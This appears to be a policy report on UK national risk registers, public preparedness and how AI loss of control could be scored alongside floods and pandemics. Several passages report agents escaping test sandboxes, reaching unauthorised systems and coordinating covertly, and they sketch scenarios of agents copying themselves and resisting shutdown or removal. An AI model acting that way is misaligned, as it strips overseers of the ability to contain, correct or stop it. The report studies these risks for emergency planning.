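The answer also depends on estimates of how well the measures work. If the stockpile prevented 2% of deaths for each £20 million instead of 1%, spending on the epidemic would prevent more deaths from the start, 40 compared with 36. Officials may know as little about the effect of a stockpile as they do about the chance of an epidemic, so these estimates would need ranges too.

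A measure that helps with several hazards could prevent even more deaths for the same money. If spending £20 million on hospital generators prevented eight expected deaths in each of five emergencies, it would prevent 40 in total, more than the first £20 million could prevent in either the heatwave or the epidemic. A government that considered each risk separately might never buy the generators, because they would look like poor value for any single risk. The planning assumptions help governments avoid this mistake.

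The National Audit Office cites analysis for the Climate Change Committee, the government's climate advisers, which found average benefits of more than £10 for every £1 spent on heat alerts and heatwave planning, and a similar ratio for water efficiency. Heatwaves are below pandemics on the 2026 matrix in both likelihood and impact. Officials would need the same kind of estimate for pandemic measures before deciding whether to move money from pandemics to heatwaves. An average return can also be much higher than the return on the next pound, as in the invented example.

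More money doesn't always buy as much protection as expected. The government doubled its capital funding for flood and coastal defences in England to £5.2 billion over the six years to 2027, but auditors found that the programme was forecast to protect fewer properties than expected. The environment department, Defra, acknowledged this in *Coverage of NAO report on resilience to flooding* (2023).

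### Has the message reached households?

The government also wants the public to prepare, though it doesn't expect most people to read the register. The Cabinet Office's *UK Public Survey of Risk Perception, Resilience and Preparedness 2026* (2026) covered 10,791 adults from online panels between February and May 2026. Only 13% thought their household was largely or totally prepared for an emergency, the same as a year earlier, and 50% thought theirs was slightly prepared or not prepared at all.

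Worry about some emergencies grew between 2025 and 2026, but people did not become noticeably better prepared. The share who thought war was likely or very likely to affect their local area within two years rose from 19% to 28%, and the share who thought the same of a terrorist attack rose from 20% to 25%. The share who felt that the UK as a whole was not at all prepared rose from 20% to 24%.

In the survey, 74% agreed that there were effective actions people could take, and 69% thought it important to prepare even for unlikely emergencies. But 82% gave the UK government full or a large amount of responsibility for preparing for emergencies in their area, while only 31% gave themselves that much.

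According to Influence's *Emergency preparedness too expensive, worrying and wasteful so what's next* (2026), 69% of respondents did not recall seeing any information about preparedness in the previous year. Only half of those who did recall some had acted on it, which is at most about 15% of the whole sample. The government planned to start a public campaign later in 2026.

None of this measures the effect of the 2026 register, which came out two months after the survey ended. BCI recommends national registers to businesses as a trusted overview that can help them set priorities. A count of firms that bought a generator or rewrote a plan after reading a register would be better evidence.

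### Whose judgement is it?

A more basic objection is that governments should be careful about giving registers more influence. In a 2012 article in *Security Dialogue*, Jonas Hagmann and Myriam Dunn Cavelty argued that the British, Dutch and Swiss governments presented their risk assessments as objective and glossed over the political decisions, limited information and scientific uncertainty behind them. They called this "security scientism". According to Lidén's summary in *National Risk Assessments* (2021), they concluded that registers encourage an unjustified paternalism, in which officials decide "on behalf of the civil population" what it needs protection from, without giving it a say.

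Some of the judgements are easy to find, such as how many deaths are as bad as £1 billion of damage and whether harm to people abroad should count. It is harder to see how officials have framed a hazard. Lidén gives the example of terrorism, which people describe as a problem of warfare, crime, religion, mental health, poverty or racism, among other things. An impact score of 4 doesn't show which description officials chose, but the choice affects what the government does next. Officials who treat terrorism as a crime will tend to look to the police for solutions, while those who see it as a result of social exclusion may look to schools and housing.

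The public survey lends some support to the critique. The Cabinet Office uses it to guide its communications and monitor trends. The survey's questions on risk cover how likely people think different emergencies are and how much they expect to be affected. Asking people how they would weigh deaths against economic damage would give the public more influence over the scores.

Lidén points out that several European governments had identified a pandemic as the most serious risk while public attention was fixed on terrorism. In this case, the experts' ranking was a useful correction to the public's worries. A government that followed public concern before 2020 might have ranked pandemics lower, and its ministers would still have made political judgements about which dangers mattered, but without writing them down.

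Publication also lets critics challenge a register's assumptions and the government's response to the risks it lists. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience could question the fatality ratio in the pandemic scenario only because it could find out what the ratio was. Auditors can choose a risk from the published list and ask what the responsible department has done about it, work that Heppleston (2024) described at the National Audit Office in *How civil servants can overcome the challenges to managing risks in government*. Hagmann and Dunn Cavelty's criticism is therefore strongest where a government publishes a score without the assumptions behind it, and weaker in Switzerland, where anyone can look up and dispute the price officials put on a death.

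The British government publishes its risk register but not its assessment of the 23 response capabilities, so the public can see much more about the dangers than about how ready the government is for them. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a list of weak points would help an attacker. But that is a poor reason to withhold everything about readiness for floods or heatwaves, which aren't attacks. In the survey, 84% of people wanted the government to share information about its emergency plans.

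## How has AI been added to national risk assessments since 2023?

Since August 2023 the UK government has classed AI as a chronic risk, so AI has never had a position on the matrix. By 2026 the government also required departments to show how AI worsens their own risks, and it had begun planning for emergencies involving AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little human supervision. Some assessments in other countries handle AI differently, which affects whether readers can compare AI with a flood or a pandemic.

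### Named in 2023 but not scored

The 2023 edition of the UK's National Risk Register seems to have been the first to treat AI as a national risk in its own right. The UK Government classed it as a chronic risk, alongside climate change, antimicrobial resistance, and serious and organised crime. Officials had just stopped scoring chronic risks, so the register covers them in a short section after the matrix.

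The other three entries gave some idea of scale, such as the cost of organised crime (at least £37 billion a year), but the AI entry had no such figure. It contrasted the promise of faster drug development with "a range of potential risks" and "uncertainty about its transformative impact", without describing any event that might happen. Much of the rest listed government policies, including plans for the first global summit on AI safety.

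Elsewhere in the section, officials named two harms: more misinformation and disinformation, and a loss of economic competitiveness if the country handled AI badly. Both are gradual, which fits the chronic label. But officials also wrote that advances in AI had implications "spanning chronic and acute risks", so they already expected AI to play some part in sudden emergencies, though they gave no example.

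In January 2025 the UK government repeated that passage almost word for word but replaced the longer entry with a list of 26 sources of chronic risk. The list included "Impacts from use and capability of artificial intelligence (AI)" under technology and cybersecurity. The analysis behind it was still classified, so for almost six months people outside government could read only the title of the AI assessment.

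### What the AI chapter covers and omits

The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, has a four-page chapter on AI. The chapter focuses on frontier AI, meaning highly capable models that can perform a wide range of tasks.

Most of the chapter covers the misuse of AI and its harmful side effects. Criminals can use it to commit fraud and produce child sexual abuse material, and it lets less skilled attackers break into computer systems. Hostile actors can "poison" a model by adding harmful material to its training data, which skews its answers. Models that learn from biased data can treat some groups unfairly. Automation could remove jobs, particularly repetitive ones in finance and insurance, which would reduce income tax revenue. The chapter also briefly mentions privacy, copyright, energy use and global inequality.

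In the short term, the analysts think AI-made disinformation could increase mistrust of government, the media and technology companies, and openly available models could help unsophisticated attackers. They are less sure how many jobs will disappear and how many new ones will replace them. They also raise the possibility of an arms race between states, which would make it harder to agree on how to manage misuse.

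A diagram connects AI to seven other risks, five chronic and two acute. The chronic risks are organised crime, fraud, disinformation, the dominance of large technology companies, and harm to vulnerable people. The acute risks are cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, in which a hostile person uses AI as a tool. The second group is included because someone might use frontier AI to design a biological weapon.

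The chapter doesn't cover AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Its closest remark is that rapid advances could outpace safety measures. It also omits the more ordinary danger that a hospital or an electricity company might come to depend on an AI system that then fails.

It doesn't estimate the size of any of these harms either, although the same document does for organised crime. Its one prominent figure is that the computing power used to train AI models doubles every three to four months, or grows 8- to 16-fold in a year. That figure, from a 2023 review, measures how fast the technology was growing, which is a poor guide to how much damage it might do.

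The government does give planners an example of how to use the chapter, a workshop exercise that combines AI with two other chronic risks, cyber threats and skills shortages. In the scenario, criminals use AI to design better ransomware (software that locks victims' files until they pay), so attacks become more frequent and more serious. Firms try to hire more security staff, but there aren't enough trained people, and many firms stay exposed. The exercise can help a company decide whether to train its own staff, but not whether to spend more on protection against ransomware than on flood protection.

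The chapter may also become outdated. The government calls the whole analysis a snapshot and plans to publish a new one before the current Parliament ends, which could be as late as the summer of 2029. Departments now reassess floods and power failures on a rolling basis, while AI, one of the fastest-changing risks, is in the public document that is updated less often. Officials may update their internal versions more frequently.

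### The register the public cannot see

In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Jarvis, 2026), the minister made no commitment either way, replying that officials kept every entry under review and that AI was already in the *Chronic Risks Analysis*. The minister also mentioned a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which covers "the full spectrum of AI risks that could impact the UK" and includes loss-of-control scenarios.

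Very little else about this register is public. It covers national security, defence, the economy and society, but it is unclear how many scenarios it contains, what period they cover, whether officials score them for likelihood and impact, or who outside the department checks the work. The register probably grew out of the UK Government's promise to set up a central team to identify and monitor AI risks. The government made that promise in its 2023 white paper on AI and repeated it in that year's National Risk Register.

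The word "scenarios" normally refers to specific events, so officials have presumably written down at least one way in which people might lose control of an AI system. The method for the National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA) also starts with specific scenarios. If DSIT then used the same scales as the NSRA, ministers can already compare an AI emergency with a pandemic in private. If it used different ones, the government has two assessments whose results cannot be compared, as with the matrix and the *Chronic Risks Analysis*.

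Two further answers in March from Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, added little about the method. Asked whether the modelling of frontier AI risks was adequate, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, pointed to the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Asked about risks from advanced AI across government, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, acknowledged "the possibility of very rapid progress with transformative impacts on society and national security". Such progress would be much more sudden than the gradual erosion by which the government defines a chronic risk. Narayan didn't mention the AI risk register in the second answer, although the question was about exactly what that register is for.

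Responsibility for the AI register may have moved since. By September 2026 Narayan was minister for AI, working in both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and it is unclear which department now keeps the register. If it moved to the Cabinet Office, which runs the NSRA, it would be easier to use the same method for both.

### July 2026: AI inside other risks

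The UK government added risks to the National Risk Register in July 2026, but none was an AI scenario. It again gave "the evolving impact of artificial intelligence" as an example of a chronic risk. The classified assessment could still include a scenario in which people lose control of AI, since the government acknowledges leaving some sensitive subjects out of the public version.

AI can now formally affect the scores of acute risks, because departments must show at every update how chronic risks such as AI affect them. The guide's example is cyber attack, where AI can automate launching attacks, make them faster and more efficient, and lower the barrier to entry. Defence Online likewise described AI as speeding up the sophistication and spread of attacks.

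The department would have to revisit each judgement behind the likelihood score for a cyber attack on a water company. With AI, more of the groups that want to cut off a city's water could do it, because they no longer need as many skilled programmers, though AI probably doesn't change how many groups want to. It could make the company more or less vulnerable, since attackers and defenders can both use it to find flaws. The impact score might also rise if automation let one group attack several companies on the same day.

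AI already gives defenders a measurable benefit. In two government pilots, staff used it to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of software code across 18 departments, according to Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. These figures don't show that defenders are ahead, because nobody can count the flaws that attackers have found and kept secret. But since AI helps defenders as well as attackers, a department can't account for its effect just by adding a few percentage points to every cyber risk.

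The matrix does not show the result of this work. Cyber attacks on infrastructure had the same position in 2023, 2025 and 2026, with a moderate impact and a 5–25% chance over two years. AI may still have had a large effect, because the chance could have risen from 6% to 24% without the point leaving its column. The position is also an average of several kinds of attack.

In the 2025 matrix, the largest chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks shared a cell with a national power failure. In 2026 they moved to the left of it, which means that officials now consider them less likely than a national power failure. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* links this group of attacks to AI-designed biological weapons. Officials may have thought AI's effect was small, found that other evidence outweighed it, or rewritten the scenario. The matrix doesn't show which, and the guide doesn't give a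 figure for AI's effect on any risk.

Asking each department to do this separately creates a further difficulty, because each one has to judge how fast AI will improve. If the health department expects rapid progress and the environment department expects almost none, that difference alone will make a cyber attack on hospitals look worse than one on waterworks. The government says it monitors how current and emerging AI capabilities affect the register's risks. A shared forecast would be the obvious next step, but it is unclear whether the departments have one.

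The Cabinet Office's progress report, published the same day, classed AI as a longer-term challenge. It mentioned the economy, jobs, social trust and realistic "deepfakes" that spread false news. Its list of incidents that had needed a cross-government response in the past year included heatwaves, storms, terrorist attacks and disease outbreaks, but no AI incidents.

### The incidents of summer 2026

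In a letter of 4 September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the House of Commons science committee asked Narayan about a case in July in which several OpenAI agents had escaped the limits of a test.

Three days after the letter, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* about a series of such incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute had reported. In each case, people left an agent to work on a task for hours or days, and it did things they hadn't intended. One agent used a previously unknown flaw to break out of an isolated test environment. Others got into real systems they were not meant to reach, or tried to get people to act in the outside world. In one case, hundreds of agents coordinated through an unintended channel for several days.

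Several circumstances made the incidents less alarming. All of them began in testing or development, sometimes with safeguards deliberately reduced. Some test environments had faulty settings, and some tasks were impossible to complete as instructed. Some agents had been told they were in a simulation and continued to act on that assumption after reaching the real internet. Narayan concluded that existing security best practices and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents.

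According to the same statement, all the affected organisations had met their own countries' cyber security standards. Both claims can be true if the standards require less than best practice. In that case, planners can learn little from a company's compliance about whether it could withstand agents like these.

AI capabilities are also changing faster than the government's documents. In May 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. On that trend, the tasks would have become about ten times as long between July 2025, when the government published its chapter on AI, and December 2026.

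The government responded by committing £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and the other to build a capability for responding to incidents with AI agents. Narayan didn't say how much each would get. The sum is striking because AI has no position on the matrix, while the high scores of other risks have no visible link to spending. Ministers evidently don't need a score before they fund preparations. They may have relied on the classified assessment or the AI risk register, or simply reacted to the summer's events.

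### Planning without a published scenario

On 12 October, in a second statement, Narayan confirmed that officials were "developing our plans for how government should respond when AI agents cause serious harm". The National Cyber Security Centre, the culture and digital department and the AI Security Institute were involved. The minister described this work as the first steps. A response team would have to find out quickly what had gone wrong, contain it and support the people affected.

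The government's general plans would cover some of the consequences, such as the need for water tankers if an agent shut down a city's supply, but they might not help anyone stop the agent. *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), a Cabinet Office press release issued the same day, warned that a major incident with AI agents could move faster and spread wider than the incidents governments are designed to handle, and would require new expertise.

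The public can see the capability being planned but not a scenario for it, so it is hard to judge whether the new team should be ready for one compromised hospital or for several hundred agents in many organisations at once. The people in government building the team could judge this if they are using the loss-of-control scenarios in the AI risk register.

According to the October statement, a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill was going through the House of Lords, and ministers were considering whether to strengthen the regime so that operators of essential services would understand and guard against loss of control as well as AI-assisted attacks. One idea was to identify and report near misses. This would also help risk assessment, because near misses are much more common than disasters and show how often only the last safeguard works.

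Soon afterwards, on 18 November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements for AI safety. The first was that the country had no definitions of acceptable harm and no risk thresholds. Vlek made a similar complaint about the Dutch national assessment. Another gap was that nobody had to report incidents. Companies had so far cooperated voluntarily, but the committee pointed out that this did not guarantee disclosure. Any count of AI incidents is therefore a minimum, and a likelihood estimated from it would probably be too low.

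An AI Taskforce chaired by Lord Vallance, the former chief scientific adviser, is now responsible for wider work and reports directly to the prime minister. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on other countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Narayan did not mention the National Risk Register in either statement, and the July edition is still current. Because risks are reassessed on a rolling basis, officials could add an AI scenario fairly quickly.

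### AI in other countries' assessments

In the United States, RAND's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risk, which supported government work required by a 2022 law, treated AI as one of six hazards. It lists AI as a whole rather than a particular AI emergency, so the list is closer to a set of themes than to a matrix of scenarios. Unlike the *Chronic Risks Analysis*, it puts AI beside nuclear war, but it includes no ordinary floods or power failures for comparison.

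In March 2025, the White House ordered a separate National Risk Register to quantify natural and deliberate risks to infrastructure. That scope would include an attack in which someone used AI, but it might not include damage to a power grid by an AI agent pursuing a harmless task, because that damage would be neither natural nor deliberate.

The current full Dutch assessment dates from 2022, so its scores cannot reflect what has happened since 2023. None of the nine top scenarios in its combined list is specifically about AI, and the closest is an attack on a cloud provider. Swiss experts have scored a long cyber campaign against several sectors. AI could make either event more likely, but as in Britain, a new score would not show how much of the change was due to AI. The national summaries due at the European Commission by the end of 2026 may show how many EU countries now treat AI as a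 separate risk.

Ireland's cyber security centre, NCSC-IE, has carried out a narrower exercise in its *2026 NCSC AI Cyber Security Risk Assessment* (2026), which concerns the use of AI by public bodies. The centre intends to use the assessment to revise its security guidance for them. Unlike the British matrix, it could help a hospital manager decide how to install an AI system safely. But because it covers only one technology in one sector, a minister couldn't use it to compare the risk from AI with the risk from a pandemic.

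Researchers in Australia have come closest to producing a national score for AI, using the British method. The Strategist's *AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) reports that 64 experts in AI and governance assessed five threats on a national scale. One was "unreliable agent actions", in which people rely on AI agents that turn out to be untrustworthy. The researchers concluded that general-purpose AI posed risks to national security and that existing measures against them were inadequate.

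This was not a government assessment, and the researchers were also taking part in a political argument over AI rules. Australia's Productivity Commission, which advises the government on economic policy, had called for a pause on new rules for high-risk AI until officials had worked out which risks existing regulators could handle. People who study AI risks may also rate them higher than other experts would. Even so, the exercise shows that a group can apply the British procedure to AI threats. It is less clear whether the resulting scores would be good enough to list alongside those for floods.

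### Scenario, driver or theme

National risk assessments include AI as a scored scenario, a driver or a theme. A scored scenario is a specific AI emergency with its own likelihood and impact scores. A driver changes the scores of other risks. A theme is a chapter or heading that covers AI in general.

| How AI appears | Example | What a reader can compare | What the reader can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
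| Scored scenario | The five threats in the Australian research | A particular AI emergency with other scored emergencies | AI's effect on all the other risks |
| Driver | The British register in 2026 | Attacks with accidents and natural hazards, after officials have allowed for AI | How much of each score is due to AI |
| Theme | The *Chronic Risks Analysis* | The kinds of harm AI may do, and their links to other problems | How large the harms are, unless analysts estimate them |

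A driver can be as important as any single entry in the register without changing the matrix. In an invented example, ten kinds of attack would each kill 500 people, and AI raises the chance of each from 6% to 8% over two years. That adds 10 expected deaths per kind of attack, or 100 in total. None of the ten points on the matrix moves, because 6% and 8% are in the same likelihood column. A single new kind of attack with a 20% chance of killing 500 people would also add 100 expected deaths, but it would get its own number on the matrix, a page in the register and a lead department.

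Treating AI as a driver of existing risks lets departments use what they already know. The environment department knows how long a city can manage without water, and it would need that knowledge whether or not an attacker used an AI agent. A separate AI entry would either repeat the department's work or leave it out. The approach is weaker when no existing entry covers the risk. A department can adjust its score for a cyber attack, but damage caused by an AI agent with no hostile person behind it may not belong on any department's list.

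A scored scenario would solve that problem and let a minister compare the AI emergency directly with others. But it would also tempt readers to treat one point as the whole of AI risk, just as a single influenza scenario once stood for every kind of pandemic. A theme avoids this by covering many harms at once, including gradual ones, such as job losses, that don't happen on a particular date. It can also cover decades without needing a probability for each year. However, readers of the chapter still won't know whether AI or antimicrobial resistance is likely to do more harm.

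A government could use all three, as long as it counted each harm once. If the chance of a cyber attack on water is 8% and AI accounts for 2 percentage points of that, a government that adds a new entry for AI-assisted attacks on water should subtract those 2 points from the old one. Otherwise the two entries will add up to 10%. It would need to do the same for expected deaths and costs.

British officials could make the driver approach much more informative without adding new risks. For every entry that AI affects, they could publish two likelihoods, one assuming AI stays at its present level for the next two years and one assuming it improves as fast as they expect. This would be easier than estimating the risk in a world without AI, which nobody can observe any more. If the figures were 6% and 8%, a water company would know that AI was a modest part of its problem. If they were 6% and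 20%, it would know that a plan based on last year's attacks was probably out of date.

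## Could AI loss of control be scored like other emergencies?

Officials could place AI loss of control on the British matrix, but its position would depend mostly on the scenario they chose. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, contain or stop an AI system. Like an entry for floods, an entry for loss of control would need a specific scenario, an impact score, a lead department, a planned response and, hardest to supply, a likelihood within a fixed period.

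### Three grades of loss of control

"Loss of control" covers too wide a range of events for one score. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Read broadly, that includes an incident in which a coding agent wiped a company's database after its users had told it not to change anything. The International AI Safety Report counts only cases with "no clear path to regaining control", which would exclude the database incident.

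Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts these events into three grades. In the full study behind it, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. The grades are:

- Deviation: an event that causes some harm or inconvenience, is easy to contain, and costs less than about $1.4 billion.
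- Bounded loss of control: an event that causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control: a permanent catastrophe for all of humanity, such as extinction.

The $1.4 billion line is the highest economic threshold in the 2011 American risk assessment, adjusted for inflation. It is a little over £1 billion, roughly where level 4 begins on the British cost scale. The researchers don't count deviations as true loss of control. The House of Commons science committee described a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Under the researchers' definition, this would probably be a deviation.

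Eight of the 12 detailed scenarios are bounded and four are strict. The least costly would cost about $30 billion and the most costly, human extinction, $550 trillion. All 12 would score 5 for impact if they did that much damage in the UK, although the worst is about 18,000 times as costly as the mildest. The researchers usually set the disaster in the United States, whose economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so a British version of the mildest scenario might score 4.

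The study plots severity against persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm, but uses the same economic estimate for both. As a result, the chart can't show an AI system that has done little damage so far but that nobody can shut down. This weakness matters for planners because responders would urgently want to know about such a system while they still had time to act.

Stix and colleagues also warn that loss of control can happen so gradually that nobody can say exactly when it happened, whereas an acute risk is supposed to be a discrete event. Officials could partly solve this problem by defining the start as an observable event, such as an operator's first failed attempt to shut the system down.

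### Three scenarios in three different cells

The table below uses the British thresholds to score one invented scenario for each grade. The harms and likelihoods are assumptions for illustration. The bounded scenario resembles one in the literature in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical systems and resists removal.

| Grade | Scenario | Assumed harm in the UK | Assumed chance in five years | Likelihood score | Impact score |
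|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | An agent deletes a hospital group's appointment system, and staff restore it within three days | £40 million, no deaths | 60% | 5 | 2 |
| Bounded | An agent copies itself across several cloud providers and disrupts payments, ports and hospitals for two weeks | £15 billion, 300 deaths | 3% | 3 | 5 |
| Strict | AI systems take control permanently and nobody survives | 69 million deaths | 0.1% | 1 | 5 |

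At the extremes, the scenarios are four columns and three rows apart. An error of a factor of three in any of the likelihoods would move a point by at most one column. People disagree about the strict scenario by much more than that, but the choice of scenario still has a very large effect. It matters even within the bounded grade. A version in which engineers removed the agent in two days might cost £2 billion, kill 30 people and have an 8% chance of happening. It would then score 4 on both axes.

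The deviation would probably not qualify for the register, because it is too small to challenge central government. The strict and bounded scenarios would both be in the top row, with the strict one two columns to the left. Yet the strict scenario's expected death toll is 69,000, compared with nine for the bounded one.

The bounded scenario is the best choice for emergency planning because people can still respond after it happens, by hunting for remaining copies of the agent, running hospitals on paper and rebuilding systems, while only prevention helps against extinction. Apollo Research similarly recommends different legal obligations and responses for each grade, because treating them alike could lead governments to overreact to small failures and prepare too little for serious crises. But if officials scored only the bounded scenario, they would need to say clearly that it isn't the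 worst that AI might do.

### Two years or five?

The official definitions suggest using the five-year period for non-malicious risks, since in most accounts of loss of control nobody intends the harm. However, the period for attacks is shorter because of rapid change, and AI also changes quickly. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) cites tests of how long a software task AI can complete alone with about 50% success. That length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, a 180-fold increase.

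Some events would also fit both categories. In one of the five futures, operators lose control through misalignment (a system pursues goals that its makers didn't intend), sabotage, or failures that spread from agent to agent. Only sabotage is malicious. Investigators might not know the cause for weeks, and the effects on a hospital could be the same in each case.

The assessment period can change the score if the danger is growing. Suppose the annual chance of a bounded event doubles every year and adds up to 3% over five years. Only about 0.3% would fall in the first two years, so the event would score 2 for likelihood over two years and 3 over five. Five years is the better period because a two-year score would leave out about nine-tenths of the five-year risk, which new laws and response teams could still reduce. Officials would have to revise the estimate often, which the register's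 rolling process already allows.

### What evidence could support a likelihood?

Past incidents are the most familiar evidence. *AI companies shouldn't wait for failure to build safeguards* (Wray, 2026) cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which counted 233 documented AI incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025. That 55% rise could reflect riskier systems, wider use or better reporting, and the count isn't limited to loss of control.

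The lack of a bounded event so far is also weak evidence. If capable agents have been in wide use for two years without one, statisticians could rule out, with 95% confidence, only a rate above 1.5 such events a year. Near misses would tell officials more. Suppose agents escape their limits ten times a year, so there are 50 escapes in five years:

| Share of escapes that become bounded events | Chance of at least one in five years | Likelihood score |
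|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 2 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 3 |
| 1 in 100 | 40% | 5 |

Better reporting would show how often agents escape, but the score depends just as much on how often an escape becomes uncontrollable. Investigators could learn something about the second by recording how long each escape lasted, how far the agent got and which safeguard finally stopped it.

Model evaluations test what an AI system can do, such as break into a computer network or copy itself. A model that can't do these things is unlikely to cause a bounded event, so the tests can help rule out danger. They are less useful for estimating the danger from a model that can do them. Stix and colleagues found no consensus on which abilities a system would need to cause loss of control, or how strong those abilities would have to be. Apollo Research has also warned that a model's awareness of being tested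 can undermine the results.

The British score for an attack is based on judgements of intent, capability and vulnerability. Analysts could organise this evidence about AI in a similar way, by judging how often a system acts against its instructions, what it can do, and what access it has. Stix and colleagues concentrate on access because governments can act on it without settling the arguments about the other two. They suggest that operators ask where the system works, what tools and resources it can use, and what it may do without permission.

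Officials could measure some of this directly, for example by asking every water company how many AI agents can change its pump settings without a person's approval. If none can, the risk is lower, although a capable agent might still exploit a software flaw to gain access.

Expert forecasts are the third kind of evidence, but forecasters can disagree widely about when very capable AI will arrive. The Government Office for Science considers both early and later arrival plausible. In one of its five scenarios, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, but in the other four it has not reached that level by 2030.

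Suppose one forecaster expects such AI in 2027 and another expects it in 2050. A five-year window starting now would include only the first date. But a central estimate of 2050 still leaves some chance that it arrives before 2032, so officials would need the whole range of each forecast.

They would also need to know how likely a disaster is once such AI exists, because a forecast of when it will arrive doesn't include that probability. In the next table, the early forecaster gives very capable AI an 80% chance of arriving within five years, and the late forecaster gives it 10%. Both assume a 1% chance of a bounded event if it doesn't arrive by then.

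| Chance of a bounded event if very capable AI arrives | Five-year chance, early forecaster | Five-year chance, late forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.8% (score 3) | 1.1% (score 3) |
| 10% | 8.2% (score 4) | 1.9% (score 3) |
| 40% | 32% (score 5) | 4.9% (score 3) |

Disagreement about when very capable AI will arrive doesn't affect the score if such AI is fairly safe, but shifts the score by two columns if such AI is very dangerous. Better forecasts of the arrival date would therefore not be enough to place the risk on the matrix.

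Capability may not be the main cause of loss of control. In the Government Office for Science's "Open Frontier" scenario, progress slows after 2028, but rogue AI systems still gather resources, evade shutdown and cause service outages. In its "Augmented Growth" scenario, AI is more capable but generally acts as intended, because earlier accidents led to better safety work. These scenarios show why an assessor should consider safeguards and access as well as capability, although they are not predictions.

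Apollo's researchers expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has enough ability and access for a single malfunction to cause loss of control. They argue that a disaster is then very likely eventually unless countermeasures succeed, because no complex technology has ever been free of unknown faults. This is a good reason to keep safeguards in place permanently, but it doesn't show how likely a disaster is within five years. With a constant annual chance of 10%, a disaster becomes 99% likely within 44 years, while with a chance of 0.1% this takes about 4,600 years.

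### Who would own it, and what could they do?

An entry for AI loss of control would force the government to name a lead department. The minister for AI works in two departments. Many regulators deal with some AI harms, but no body coordinates their work, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). If an AI agent cut off a city's water, the environment department could send water tankers, but another department would have to find the agent, deal with the company that made it and decide when it was safe to reconnect the pumps.

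Rating AI loss of control as catastrophic might bring it further attention. The UK Government has been strengthening the arrangements for each catastrophic risk, with the Cabinet Office and the lead department jointly chairing its risk board where appropriate. Unresolved issues go to a committee of ministers responsible for resilience. Ministers can use these arrangements to find out who is in charge of a pandemic and what has been done since the last meeting. It would be useful if they could do the same for a rogue AI system.

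In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience made the most detailed British case for treating AI as an emergency. Nathan Gevao summarises its proposals in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. The government would need information about threats, measures to prevent them, and regular tests of readiness that included leading AI companies. In a crisis, it would also need strong legal powers to demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents. None of this strictly requires an entry in the register, but planners need a scenario to run a realistic exercise, and an entry would give every department the same one.

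In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of power to restrict or halt the deployment of AI among the gaps in British arrangements. A month earlier, its chair, Liam Byrne, said senior officials had admitted that the government had "still not decided how or when it will act" (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

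New powers would have limits, because American and Chinese firms develop most of the leading models outside the UK's jurisdiction. An order to restrict access could work on a service that a company runs itself, but it would do little to stop people using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, once copies had spread. TIME nevertheless suggested that the Centre's proposals could appeal to other countries with limited jurisdiction over AI companies.

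Chatham House (2026) considers international coordination on AI close to impossible at present because the United States and China put national advantage first. It advises governments and companies to plan how they would use the aftermath of a crisis to reach agreement. A British plan would therefore need to cover which foreign governments to call on the first day and what to ask of them, as well as how to restore the hospitals.

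### The case against an entry

Critics could reasonably object that any likelihood would be invented. In *AI safety*, a briefing for MPs, Rough (2026) notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. If officials gave the bounded scenario a 3% chance, readers might trust that figure as much as one based on decades of flood records. A low score could also become an excuse to do nothing.

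The register already includes very uncertain estimates. Its entry for a mass IT outage has a likelihood range from 1% to more than 25%. Officials could publish an equally wide range for loss of control and give their reasons for both ends. The summary matrix would reduce that range to a single point, so they could leave loss of control off the matrix and publish only the detailed page.

Overlap with existing entries is a more practical problem. Of the eight bounded scenarios that Stix and colleagues identified, two involve disruption of critical infrastructure, two involve an engineered pandemic and one involves a cyber incident. The register already covers consequences like these, and officials try not to list several risks with nearly the same effects. The other three scenarios concern war, economic disruption and the manipulation of people, and are harder to match to a single existing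 entry.

Covid-19 showed that emergencies with similar consequences can need different measures, and this is probably true of AI as well. After a faulty software update, engineers repair a fault that doesn't change while they work. In the bounded scenario, an agent could copy itself back into a system they had just restored, so they would have to find and isolate every copy before starting repairs, perhaps while avoiding networks the agent could monitor. A general plan for an IT outage might have them start repairs too early.

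The capped impact scale is harder to defend, because it would give the two-week disruption and human extinction the same score. Officials could at least state the range of possible harm in words and figures beside the score.

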